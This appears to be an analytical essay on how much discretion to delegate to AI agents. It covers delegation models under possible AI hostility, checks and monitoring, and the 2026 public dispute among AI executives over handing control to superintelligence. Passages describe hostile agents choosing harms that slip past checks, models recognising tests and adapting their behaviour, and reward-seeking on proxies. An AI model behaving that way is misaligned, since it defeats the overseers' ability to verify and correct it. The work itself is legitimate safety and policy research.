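If there is a 10% chance that the Bank is hostile, ministers should let it choose any rate from about 2.95% to 5.05%. Full delegation is better than ministers deciding alone only if the chance of hostility is below one in seven, but some discretion remains worthwhile until that chance reaches one half.

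The condition for s does not depend on the expertise gap L, so a principal who thinks there is a 10% chance of hostility should permit 52% of the range whether the gap is 4 or 4,000. The permitted interval still widens as L grows, so the uncertainty principle partly holds, but the interval's share of the range does not rise towards 100% as it does with a known bias. A principal who delegates to an agent with a known bias of 0.1 never loses more than 0.01. But with a 1% chance of hostility, the expected loss under the best limits is about 0.5 when L is 10 and about 50 when L is 100.

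The share stays constant because the gain from using an aligned agent's knowledge also grows with L². It no longer stays constant if some errors are too large for the principal to recover from. Suppose an interest rate more than three points from the right one would wreck the economy. In the worst case, the right rate is at one end of the range and a hostile Bank chooses the opposite edge of the permitted interval, so the error is half of L plus half of the interval's width. To rule out an error of more than three points, the width must be no more than 6 − L. The Bank could have two points of discretion when L is 4, one point when L is 5, and none when L is 6.

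Discretion therefore has to shrink as the gap widens, the reverse of the uncertainty principle. This is the clearest argument for capping discretion, but it works only if there is a safe default. Once L exceeds 6, ministers could cause a disaster themselves by fixing the rate in the middle of their range, so refusing to delegate no longer protects them.

### Controlling how often the agent acts and what it sees

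A hospital may be unable to tell whether an AI was right to recommend surgery for a particular patient, but it can count how many patients had surgery. The June 2026 version of Fudenberg and Liang's model relies on this difference. Each successful treatment counts as 1, each failure as −1, and each untreated patient as 0. The principal knows the treatment's success rate in each group of patients, such as an age group, but not which patients in the group will benefit. The AI is either wholly aligned or wholly hostile, and it knows how the data it receives relate to success.

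The principal has two controls. It can fix the proportion of each group that the AI treats and leave the AI to pick the patients. It can also restrict the AI's data so that the data could never show a chance of success outside certain bounds.

Fixing the share of people treated closes one loophole. The September 2025 version of Fudenberg and Liang's paper, which lacked this control, described a treatment that works for 40% of the population. Suppose that some attribute identifies exactly those people. A hostile AI could report that nobody with the attribute benefits and that two-thirds of everyone else does. This matches the known average of 40%, so the principal cannot detect the lie, and the AI treats the 60% of people whom the treatment does not help.

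A fixed treatment rate reduces the harm a hostile AI can do, but it reduces the good an aligned AI can do by just as much. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, treatment would benefit four-ninths of a group of young adults. If the AI treats four-ninths of the group, an aligned AI can choose only patients who would benefit and score 4/9, while a hostile one can choose only patients for whom treatment would fail and score −4/9. Halving the treatment rate halves both scores.

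Fudenberg and Liang judge each policy by its best and worst possible results. The policies that no alternative beats on both counts make up what they call the risk-reward frontier. When the only limits are on treatment rates, the frontier is a straight line, and each extra unit of best-case gain lowers the worst-case result by one unit. A principal should therefore not use the AI at all if it gives more than half its weight to the worst case, and should use the AI as fully as possible if it gives the worst case less than half.

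Restricting the data can make an AI worth using when it otherwise would not be. Suppose a principal puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, a hostile AI, and 3/8 on the best case, an aligned one. With unrestricted data and a treatment rate of four-ninths, the weighted score is −1/9, which is worse than treating nobody. Now suppose the data lets the AI identify patients who are certain to benefit, but never single out patients whose chance of benefiting is below one-third. The best treatment rate is then one-sixth. An aligned AI scores 1/6. The worst a hostile AI can do is treat patients with a one-third chance, which scores −1/18. The weighted score rises to 1/36, so using the AI is now better than treating nobody.

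The improvement comes from restricting the data on one side only. When a treatment usually fails, an aligned AI needs to find the exceptional patients who would benefit, while a hostile AI looks for those who are surest to be harmed. Withholding information about who would be harmed lowers the benefit an aligned AI can achieve from 4/9 to 1/6, but it lowers the harm a hostile AI can do by more, from 4/9 to 1/18. When a treatment usually works, the sensible default is to treat everybody and the AI needs to find the patients to leave out, so the information to withhold is instead about who would benefit.

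Fudenberg and Liang also work out which groups the principal should hand over first. Their formula gives these cut-offs for three age groups:

| Age group | Success rate | Weight on the worst case at which the principal stops using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 0.56 |

With limits on treatment rates alone, the cut-off would be 0.5 for every group. Data restrictions help most when the success rate is close to 50%, where treating a patient breaks even. No restriction can guarantee a chance of success above the group's own average. For young adults, that average is close enough to 50% for the principal to keep the worst case mild, but for the oldest patients it is not. The AI therefore gets discretion first where the principal is least sure whether treatment will succeed, which fits the uncertainty principle even though the AI may be hostile.

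It is less clear whether a principal could enforce data restrictions on an AI that knows far more than it does. Fudenberg and Liang let the principal choose any bounds it likes and leave for later work which bounds real data would satisfy. They also observe that AI systems can find patterns that the people using them cannot check. A capable AI might use a record that looks harmless to a hospital to identify exactly which patients would die in surgery. The principal can still count treatments however wide the knowledge gap becomes, but counting alone leaves the principal with the one-for-one trade.

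### How far to believe an adviser

A principal can also keep the decision and ask the agent for advice. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) assume that the agent reports its beliefs truthfully with a known probability. The rest of the time it may report anything, and the principal plans for the worst case.

The principal's best policy is to define what Dworczak and Smolin call a trust region. The principal takes reports inside the region at face value and treats any more extreme report as if it were the closest one inside. Capping its response to extreme reports limits the damage a hostile adviser can do by sending them, and the principal loses little when the adviser is honest and has moderate beliefs.

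They apply this to a doctor deciding whether a patient needs more tests. The doctor has examined the patient, and an AI has read the X-ray and reports a probability that the patient is ill. In the simplest version, the two possible mistakes are equally bad and an honest AI is equally likely to report any probability. The doctor should ignore the AI if the chance that it is aligned is 50% or less. If that chance is 75%, the trust region runs from 36% to 64%, and if it is 90%, the region runs from 24% to 76%. Even if the AI is 99% likely to be aligned, the doctor should treat a report of near-certain illness as a report of 92%, then combine it with the evidence from the examination.

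The width of this trust region equals the best share in the hostile-agent calculation at every probability of misalignment. When that probability is 10%, both are 0.52. In each case, the edge has to match the average true value across all the cases that end up there, which include honest agents with extreme news and hostile agents with news that points the other way. Limiting an agent's decisions can therefore be the same precaution as discounting an adviser's reports.

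Holmström's principal must promise not to revise decisions that it can see are too high. But Dworczak and Smolin prove, for cases with finitely many possible beliefs and types, that a principal with a trust region needs no such promise, because discounting extreme reports is the sensible way to read them given how a hostile adviser would behave.

Dworczak and Smolin show that, with N possible states, advice is worth having once the probability that the adviser is aligned exceeds a threshold between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the adviser knows. The threshold can be low when there are many possible states. Suppose a mechanic must find the one faulty part among ten equally likely candidates, with help from an adviser that knows the answer but is honest only 20% of the time. Even if the adviser lies the rest of the time, the part it names is faulty 20% of the time, twice the rate for a part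 picked at random. With only two candidates, an adviser that is honest half the time or less can make its reports worthless.

A wider expertise gap can therefore make an untrustworthy adviser more useful, provided that the principal has many possible responses. The mechanic can at least start by checking the part the adviser names. If the principal has only two possible actions and no information of its own, advice is never worth following when the adviser is less than 50% likely to be aligned, however many states there are. The threshold may be higher. If the losses from accepting bad applicants would add up to three times the gains from accepting good ones, the adviser must be more than 75% likely to be aligned. The principal should follow all of the adviser's advice above that level and none of it below.

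The principal in this model still has to know a good deal about the adviser, including how often an honest adviser would hold each belief. A doctor can learn that from past X-rays. A principal would find it much harder to estimate how often an honest superhuman adviser would recommend something drastic.

### One problem or every problem

The AI in Fudenberg and Liang's model decides who receives one treatment, and the adviser in Dworczak and Smolin's model reports on one question. A general-purpose AI may face many kinds of problems, and the standard for delegating all of them is far higher. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should be willing to delegate every problem only if the principal would agree with the agent's preferences after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants.

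The condition is so strict because of the word "every". If the principal and a fully understood agent ranked any two options differently, that disagreement would decide the outcome of some problem. Suppose ministers already know the right rate is 3.1% and the only choices are 3% and 3.4%. A Bank with a bias of half a point wants 3.6%, so it would choose 3.4%, and ministers would do better to choose for themselves. When they do not know the right rate, they should still let the Bank choose from a wide range. Holmström's result concerns that one problem, so it is compatible with a demand for near-perfect alignment across all problems.

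Herrmann and colleagues assume that the agent has coherent beliefs and aims. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because if delegating everything is so demanding with a rational agent, it must be even more demanding with an opaque system.

For a limited set of problems, the principal can compare averages instead. It estimates how often each problem will come up and how much harm the agent's mistakes would do, then does the same for its own decisions. The comparison has to account for the agent having options and facing situations that the principal may not. Herrmann and colleagues mention sophisticated manipulation as one such option and high-stakes automated negotiation as one such situation.

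Herrmann and colleagues isolate the effect of having access to more options with two people, Alice and Bob, who have the same beliefs and aims. Each encounters a box with an uncertain payoff and can open it or leave it shut for a payoff of 0. Alice has access to three boxes, whose average payoffs are 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the last one shut, so she earns 0.67 on average if each box is equally likely to come up. Bob has access to the same three boxes and two more, worth 2.5 and 5 on average, which raises his average to 1.9. Alice should therefore let Bob act for her if he charges less than the difference. Herrmann and colleagues add that even an agent who tried to minimise Alice's payoff could be worth using, if the worst of his options were better than the best of hers.

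They also warn that reach can make things much worse. To illustrate with numbers that are not theirs, suppose that Bob may be hostile, in which case he opens only the boxes that are bad for Alice. With the five boxes above, Alice should still delegate unless the chance of hostility exceeds about 55%. Now suppose Bob can also open a sixth box that is certain to leave Alice 100 worse off. An aligned Bob would never open it, so Alice gains nothing from his access to it, but she should now delegate only if the chance of hostility is below about 5%.

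Locking the sixth box would bring the figure back to 55% without making an aligned Bob do worse. The best limits remove options that only a hostile agent would want, much as Fudenberg and Liang's restrictions withhold information that is worth more to a hostile AI than to an aligned one. But the principal needs to know which options to remove, and an agent with greater reach may have some that the principal has never heard of.

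### What caution costs

In the calculation above, limits that guard against a hostile agent waste only a modest share of the benefit of delegation if the agent turns out to be aligned. With a 10% chance of hostility, the best limits confine the agent to about half the range. Under these limits, an aligned agent still gives the principal 89% of the benefit of full delegation, because the limits bind only near the ends of the range and most of the resulting errors are small. The other 11% can still be a large loss when the gap is wide. At L = 100 the loss is about 90, compared with zero under full delegation to an aligned agent.

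A misaligned agent might also do harm only by accident, while pursuing some unrelated aim. Dworczak and Smolin reply that they use the worst case because the principal cannot rule out any particular output, not because they assume that misaligned AI is out to cause harm.

That defence is reasonable for a principal who knows nothing about how an AI would go wrong, but a principal who knows something should use that knowledge. If a misaligned agent picks at random from the permitted decisions instead of choosing the worst, the best share at a 10% chance of misalignment rises from 52% to 76%, and full delegation beats deciding alone until the chance of misalignment reaches one half. Treating a random agent as hostile increases the principal's loss by about 5% of the loss from deciding alone, and treating a hostile agent as random increases it by 8% of that amount. Excessive caution is the slightly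 less harmful mistake in this example.

A principal who is pessimistic about the state of the world also restricts the agent less than one who is pessimistic about the agent. The principal in *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026), like the head office in *Delegation without Priors*, knows what the agent wants but prepares for the worst distribution of states. The principal's best rule still lets the decision depend on what the agent knows.

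The harder objection is that the principal needs a basis for choosing p, the probability that the agent is aligned. Dworczak and Smolin take this probability as given. Fudenberg and Liang's 2026 model does not require one, because the weight on the worst case can express how cautious the principal is. But the principal still has to choose that weight, and a hospital deciding between 0.6 and 0.8 will want to know how likely the AI is to be hostile. Fudenberg and Liang's 2025 version does tie the choice to the principal's beliefs about the AI's reliability. Herrmann and colleagues also start from the principal's beliefs about the agent's aims and accuracy.

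A rough estimate of the chance of hostility, p, may be good enough for setting limits. If p is 1% and the principal acts as if it were 10%, the mistake adds a loss of about 8% of the loss from deciding alone. The opposite mistake adds about 13%. The decision to remove limits altogether is much more sensitive to the estimate. Under full delegation, the risk of hostility adds no more loss than a known bias of 0.1 only if p is below about 1 in 5,800 when L is 10, or below about 1 in 580,000 when L is 100. Each tenfold increase in L makes the required probability a hundred times smaller.

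Estimates that precise would need evidence about how the agent behaves. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that a principal could delegate a little at first and update its beliefs as it sees the results, though this risks early harm. Herrmann and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in which a principal repeatedly chose between acting itself and delegating, and it gradually learned the better policy. They caution that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

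## The case for matching discretion to what can be checked

A principal with only a rough idea of an agent's aims can still delegate safely if it can catch bad decisions before they do harm. The third position therefore bases an agent's discretion on how much of its work the principal can check. The same agent might have almost complete freedom in one field and very little in another. A hospital could let an AI schedule its operating theatres, because anyone can see when two operations clash, but give it little say over which patients need surgery.

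### What a check is worth

Adding a check to the hostile-agent example shows how much difference checking makes. (Like the original example, this calculation does not come from the literature.) The agent is again hostile with probability p and otherwise aligned, but now someone inspects each decision before it takes effect. The inspection catches a hostile decision with probability v and wrongly flags a good one with probability f. When it flags a decision, the principal uses its default instead, which is the middle of its range.

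Count the principal's expected loss from deciding alone as 1. With no limits and no check, a hostile agent causes an expected loss of 7 and an aligned agent causes none. The check reduces the hostile agent's figure to 7(1 − v) + v, or 7 − 6v, and raises the aligned agent's to f. Full delegation is therefore better than deciding alone when

p(7 − 6v) + (1 − p)f < 1

If the check raises no false alarms and catches a share v of hostile decisions, the principal can tolerate a chance of hostility of up to 1/(7 − 6v). This limit is one in seven without a check, one in four if the check catches half of hostile decisions, and five in eight if it catches nine-tenths.

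The principal can also combine the check with limits on the range of decisions. The best limits meet the same condition as before, except that the odds of hostility are multiplied by 1 − v. If the check catches 90% of hostile decisions, the best limits are therefore the same as if the odds that the agent is hostile were cut tenfold.

| Hostile decisions caught | Highest chance of hostility at which full delegation beats deciding alone | Best share of the range if the chance is 10% | Loss under those limits, relative to deciding alone |
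|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 52% | 44% |
| 50% | 25% | 64% | 30% |
| 90% | 62.5% | 83% | 15% |
| 99% | 94% | 94% | 11% |

If ministers think there is a 10% chance that the Bank is hostile, they should let it choose from a range 2.1 points wide when they cannot check its decisions, and 3.3 points wide when they can catch nine hostile decisions in ten.

Even a perfect check would leave a loss of 10% in the last column, because a principal that catches a hostile decision still doesn't know what the right decision was.

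A low rate of false alarms matters less than a similar rate of missed hostile decisions. With v at 0.9, wrongly flagging a tenth of good decisions lowers the tolerable chance of hostility only from 62.5% to 60%. But a check that flags good and hostile decisions equally often leaves that tolerable chance at one in seven, however strict the check is, because it only makes the agent decide less often. An inspector who rejects whatever looks strange could have this problem with a superhuman agent, because its best decisions may look as strange as its worst.

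The formula treats v as a fixed number, but a hostile agent that understood the check would choose the kind of harm most likely to pass. The principal therefore needs to know how well the check works against deliberate evasion, and its success at catching honest mistakes is a poor guide to that. The expertise gap L does not appear in the formula, so it changes the threshold only if it makes checking harder.

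### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people will be able to check a shrinking share of what AI does. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result cannot fall nearly as fast, because it depends on human time and experience and on how long feedback takes to arrive. They call the growing difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify the measurability gap.

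This would explain why the first AI products to become popular produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. The two costs also divide work into four regimes:

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

An organisation that matched discretion to what can be checked would give AI agents wide freedom in the safe industrial zone and little in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use agents in both zones, because the firm keeps the gains from unverified work while other people bear much of the risk. Suppose an unchecked system would earn a firm £10 million and cause £15 million of expected harm, of which the firm would bear £3 million. The firm would gain £7 million by using it,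 but society as a whole would lose £5 million. Making the firm liable for all the harm would remove this incentive, and Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules of this kind.

Catalini and colleagues call the harm that falls on others the "Trojan Horse" externality. The agents' output satisfies what people measure but not what they wanted, much as Christiano feared. Measured production rises while hidden problems accumulate, and the economy drifts towards what they call a hollow economy, with a lot of output and little real benefit.

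They also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. Junior staff become experts by doing routine work, so a firm that automates that work stops producing the people who could later check it. Meanwhile, senior staff write down what they know, and their employers use it to train the systems that replace them. In the threshold formula, v would then fall over time even if the agent stayed the same, so a principal that never revised its limits would gradually come to give the agent too much freedom.

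Catalini and colleagues do not think this outcome is inevitable. Simulated practice could train experts faster, and better monitoring tools could let each expert check more work. But the assumption most open to challenge in their prediction of a widening gap is that verification will keep depending on scarce human time. Some checks need hardly any human time. For example, a computer can check a formal proof line by line, whoever or whatever wrote it. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the two systems may share blind spots, but this objection is much weaker when the verifier is a simple program that applies fixed rules.

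A model in *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) shows how much it matters whether checks need human time. In the model, coding agents change a piece of software. With illustrative figures, each change relies on five facts about the project, and each fact has a 5% chance of being out of date, so about 23% of changes rely on at least one outdated fact. A human reviewer who reads such a change notices the problem 80% of the time.

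Suppose the reviewers can read 100 changes a week. If the agents make 100, about 5 changes built on stale facts get through. If the agents become faster but no cleverer and make 1,000, the reviewers can read only a tenth of them, and about 208 changes built on stale facts get through. Human review then catches 8% of these changes instead of 80%. If hostile decisions escaped review at the same rate, the chance of hostility that a principal could tolerate under full delegation would fall from 45% to 15%, barely better than with no check.

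An automatic check that ran on every change and caught 90% of the problems would let through only about 23 of the 1,000. But such a check compares each change with a written record of the project owners' decisions, so it will pass a change that agrees with an outdated record. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that about half contained a file of instructions for coding agents. In the median file that named locations within the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations could not be found. This suggests that people let these records go stale, although a missing location doesn't prove that an instruction is wrong.

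Gholinejad has not measured whether the automatic checks he proposes work in practice. The objection to Catalini and colleagues is therefore strongest where people can state precisely what counts as a correct result, as they can for a proof, and much weaker for the judgement of a surgeon or a central bank.

### Setting authority task by task

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a framework for deciding how a person or an AI should hand tasks to an AI agent. They treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work, and argue that the degree of oversight should vary with the task. One task characteristic they list is verifiability. The principal can use what they call "trustless" delegation, without relying on the agent's good character, when results are easy to verify, as with mathematical proofs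 and formally checked code. If results are hard to verify, as in open-ended research, the principal needs either an agent it has strong reason to trust or expensive human oversight.

They treat reversibility separately. If an agent drafts an email or flags a database entry, people can easily undo it. Sending the email or deleting the database calls for tighter limits on authority, even if everyone could see afterwards that it was a mistake. The threshold formula also assumes that the principal can still return to its default after the check. If the check comes too late for that, v is effectively zero.

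Some tasks have no correct answer to check against. Whether a logo is compelling, for example, depends on the taste of the person who asked for it, so Tomašev and colleagues would have that person give feedback throughout the work. They also suggest that for high-stakes tasks in critical fields, rigorous monitoring could make using an AI more expensive than using a human.

The framework has most difficulty with tasks that are hard to verify, because the principal must find a trustworthy agent some other way. The natural solution is to extend an agent's freedom based on its record on tasks that people can check. But a good record on those tasks is weak evidence about the rest if the agent can tell which tasks people can check. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they also cite experiments in which advanced models recognised that they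 were being tested and adapted their behaviour.

### Authority that stays with people

Under the third position, an agent's authority can keep growing as long as checks keep improving. Gholinejad takes a stricter view, arguing that even an AI that foresees a decision's effects more accurately than every engineer does not thereby gain the right to make it. Decisions about a project involve trade-offs between costs, risks and obligations to other people, and the project's owners have to answer for them. He would let humans keep the same authority however capable agents become, and reduce only the effort of exercising it.

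In practice, people would approve a few decisions and rules, and machines would check the much larger number of individual changes against them. An agent could propose a new rule, but an accountable person would have to approve it. British monetary policy already divides authority in a similar way. In Gholinejad's view, ministers should keep the right to set the target even if the Bank could show that it would choose a better one.

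Gholinejad presents this as opinion. His argument is about who has the right to decide, so calculating expected losses could not settle it. In the models of delegation, the principal has no reason to value authority for its own sake. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has adopted principles that do provide such a reason. They hold that human institutions should keep the primary role in directing world affairs, and that people should keep their autonomy in using AI even if this somewhat reduces security and economic growth.

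A more practical worry is that when authority takes little effort to keep, it could become a formality. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal keeps the formal right to decide but approves whatever the agent proposes. Gholinejad answers that the decisions he reserves for people are few, short and stable enough for them to judge. That is plausible for a software project, but harder to believe of a national budget if only the AI understands what each option would do.

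### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much authority to give superintelligent AI, which would far surpass human intelligence. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that, according to unnamed sources, a common view inside the AI company Anthropic was that humanity should hand over some decisions. Supporters of that view argued that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it take control becomes irrational or even unethical. They gave the example that people should do much less of the driving if statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

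The example is a good argument for handing over driving, because anyone can count crashes and compare the totals. It is a weaker argument for handing over government, where people disagree about what to count.

Mills linked the view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, he spoke of wanting to hand decisions to AI where lives or safety are at stake. But she also reported that he expected that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

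Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task. He rejected AI rule outright and compared it to autocracy, which he thought greater efficiency could not justify. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, quotes him calling AI rule "a terrible idea". He thought that letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish could save lives and make people richer, but that some uses might have to slow down or stop, to protect jobs or because AI was building its own successors with too little supervision.

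Amodei's position on government resembles Gholinejad's, since it rests on legitimacy and would hold even if the AI governed well. He is willing to judge individual tasks by their results, but some tasks are also hard to check. A cancer drug may need years of trials before anyone knows whether its design was good.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and said that people had to remain in control even as the systems became more capable. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had made a similar argument on 22 November, after an Anthropic employee announced that he had used Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of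 AI a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. Wang said that society should not accept a handover and denied that one was inevitable.

The three executives agree on more than the tone of the dispute suggests. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. People outside the companies disagreed about whether to believe his denial that he supports a handover to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that such support is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record, but doubts that any AI company has a workable alternative to a handover. The only alternative he knows of that is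 not at least as bad as a handover is not building superintelligent AI.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a middle course in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. This would cap the expertise gap itself, whereas the other proposals accept the gap and adjust the agent's discretion. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

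The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the limit's level, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI favours tracking progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. That score may indicate how capable a model is, but it cannot show whether people can still check the model's work.

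## Whether bias grows along with expertise

The case for more discretion assumes that the agent's bias b stays fixed as the expertise gap L widens. But whatever makes an agent more knowledgeable could also change what it wants. If its bias grows too, the right amount of discretion depends on whether b or L grows faster.

### How fast bias would have to grow

The following calculation does not come from the literature. It uses Holmström's model, in which the principal knows the bias, and supposes that b = 0.1 × L^a. The bias b is 0.1 when the gap L is 1, and the exponent a determines how fast the bias grows with the gap. If a is 0, the bias stays at 0.1. Doubling the gap doubles the bias if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2.

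The agent's share of the range under the best cap is 1 − 2b/L. When L is 1, the share is 80% for every value of a, and the principal loses 10% as much as it would by deciding alone. The table shows the results when L rises to 10.

| Exponent a | Bias | Agent's share | Width of the permitted range | Loss, relative to deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 98% | 9.8 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 94% | 9.4 | 1.1% |
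| 1 | 1 | 80% | 8 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 37% | 3.7 | 69% |
| 2 | 10 | 0% | 0 | 100% |

If the exponent a is below 1, the agent's share approaches 100% as the gap widens. If a is above 1, the share eventually falls to zero, which happens when L is 25 for a = 1.5, but not until L is nearly 10 million for a = 1.1.

Experience with moderate gaps could mislead a principal. With a = 1.5, the permitted range widens from 0.8 when L is 1 to 3.7 when L is 10, as the uncertainty principle predicts. It is widest when L is about 11, then shrinks to nothing as L increases further.

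Much of the disagreement between the three positions depends on the value of a. Giving an agent an ever larger share of the range makes sense only if a is below 1, and Hanson's doubt that smarter agents do their principals more harm amounts to assuming that a is small. The argument for caps is much stronger if a is 1 or more. A hostile agent resembles the case where a is 1, because the best share to give it also stays the same however wide the gap is. People who would match discretion to checking don't need to know a, as long as their checks would reveal a growing bias.

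### Reasons for and against growth

The exponent a depends on how the agent's aims differ from the principal's. A Bank that always wants rates half a point too high has a constant bias, so a is 0. Suppose instead that the Bank overreacts, always wanting a rate 10% further from the middle of the range than the right one. If the right rate lies between 2% and 6%, the Bank's preferred rate is off by at most 0.2 points. If the range is ten times as wide, it can be off by 2 points. The bias grows in proportion to the range, so the best share is unchanged, as it is when a is 1. For a to be above 1, the agent's aims have to diverge from the principal's faster and faster as cases become more extreme.

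Bias could grow with expertise when an agent is trained on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite two older examples. A pneumonia classifier described in 2018 had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray, and a game-playing agent described in 2022 had learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. Both did well on cases like those they had trained on. A weak agent that pursues a proxy may find only ordinary ways of scoring well, most of which also serve the goal, while a more capable agent can search further and find the rare options that score highly but serve the goal badly.

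Developers often use such proxies because they are cheap. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes sandboxes, artificial test environments in which an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task. The scorer therefore rewards completion even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop.

On the other hand, a more capable system may understand its instructions better. Some of what looks like bias in a weak system is misunderstanding, which should become rarer as the system improves. A capable assistant told to "book the cheapest flight" will probably realise that its employer does not want three changes and a night in an airport.

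Developers can also train good aims directly. OpenAI found that training a model in realistic scenarios to be truthful and to accept correction, among other traits, improved its behaviour on several broader tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Either explanation would leave it unclear whether the method keeps working as models become more capable.

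When an agent better understands what its principal wants, the bias that comes from confusion shrinks. Better understanding does not help when the agent knows what the principal wants but wants something else, and the search for high-scoring options can increase this remaining bias.

### When a better-informed agent does worse with the same aims

Even if an agent's aims stay the same, more knowledge can make it a worse delegate. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies a principal that sees an algorithm's prediction and then either acts on it or passes the decision to an agent with private information. The model has two states and two actions. One of its examples is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment and, for many of them, a social worker decides whether to investigate.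 The social worker has information that the algorithm lacks, but may investigate too little because investigating is a burden.

To illustrate the result with invented numbers, suppose the county wants an investigation whenever the chance of maltreatment is above 30%, while the social worker investigates only above 50%. For the county, investigating a real case is worth 7, investigating a false report is worth −3, and ignoring a report is worth 0. If the algorithm estimates a 60% chance for a particular child, both would investigate, and the county's expected gain is 3.

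| What the social worker's information does to the 60% estimate | What the social worker does | County's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Moves it to 55% or 65% | Always investigates | 3 |
| Moves it to 40% or 80% | Drops the case at 40% | 2.5 |
| Moves it to 10% or 90% | Drops the case at 10% | 3.75 |

Weak information changes nothing. Moderately good information sometimes lowers the estimate to 40%, where the county still wants an investigation but the social worker does not. Very good information lowers it to 10%, where both agree to drop the case.

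Xu proves that delegating can become less valuable in this way only if, before the agent's private information arrives, both sides would take the action that the agent likes less. The new information must also be good enough to move the agent's estimate into the range where the two disagree, but not good enough to move it past that range. A principal that has to delegate can lose from the agent's extra knowledge, but one that is free to keep the decision never does, because it can act on the algorithm's prediction as before. Xu compares this with Alonso and Matouschek's finding that a principal may give less discretion to an agent with a larger informational advantage.

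The danger in Xu's model therefore comes from moderate expertise, and an extreme expert is safer. This assumes that both sides would choose the same action if they knew the state for certain. A perfectly informed social worker, for example, would investigate every real case and no others. An agent that would still disagree if fully informed, such as a hostile one, is outside the cases where Xu finds delegation worthwhile. Xu also shows that the principal never gains when the zone of disagreement widens, so growing bias would work against the benefit of growing expertise.

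### Language models as biased advisers

The effect of a bias also depends on how skilfully the agent acts on it. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Truthful AI Advisors* by having language models play the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw the state (a number between 0 and 1), its assigned bias and its payoff rule, then sent a short message. A statistical program estimated the state from what similar messages had meant in other rounds and acted on the estimate.

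The researchers set the bias at five levels from 0 to 0.12. In the basic versions, they gave the model only the payoff rule, told it to maximise its own payoff, or told it that honesty was important. They collected 39,569 messages from eight models. Four, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The other four, including GPT-4o, were not.

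The models revealed far more than the bands that Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. The table shows how much of the available information their messages carried. It omits Llama-3.3-70B, which too often failed to follow the required format.

| Assigned bias | Bands in theory | Information conveyed in theory | Information the models conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
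| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

Most models added the bias to the true state. With a bias of 0.12 and a true state of 0.5, a model would report about 0.62. Unlike the Bank in the earlier example, the models did not exaggerate further to offset the receiver's correction. Telling them to maximise their payoff made almost no difference.

If advisers behave like this, a principal who knows the bias can subtract it from the advice and lose nothing. Keeping the decision and asking for advice would then be better than delegating, which is the opposite of the standard result. With a bias of 0.12, for example, the principal would lose 0.014 under full delegation and 0.035 under the best advice that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows.

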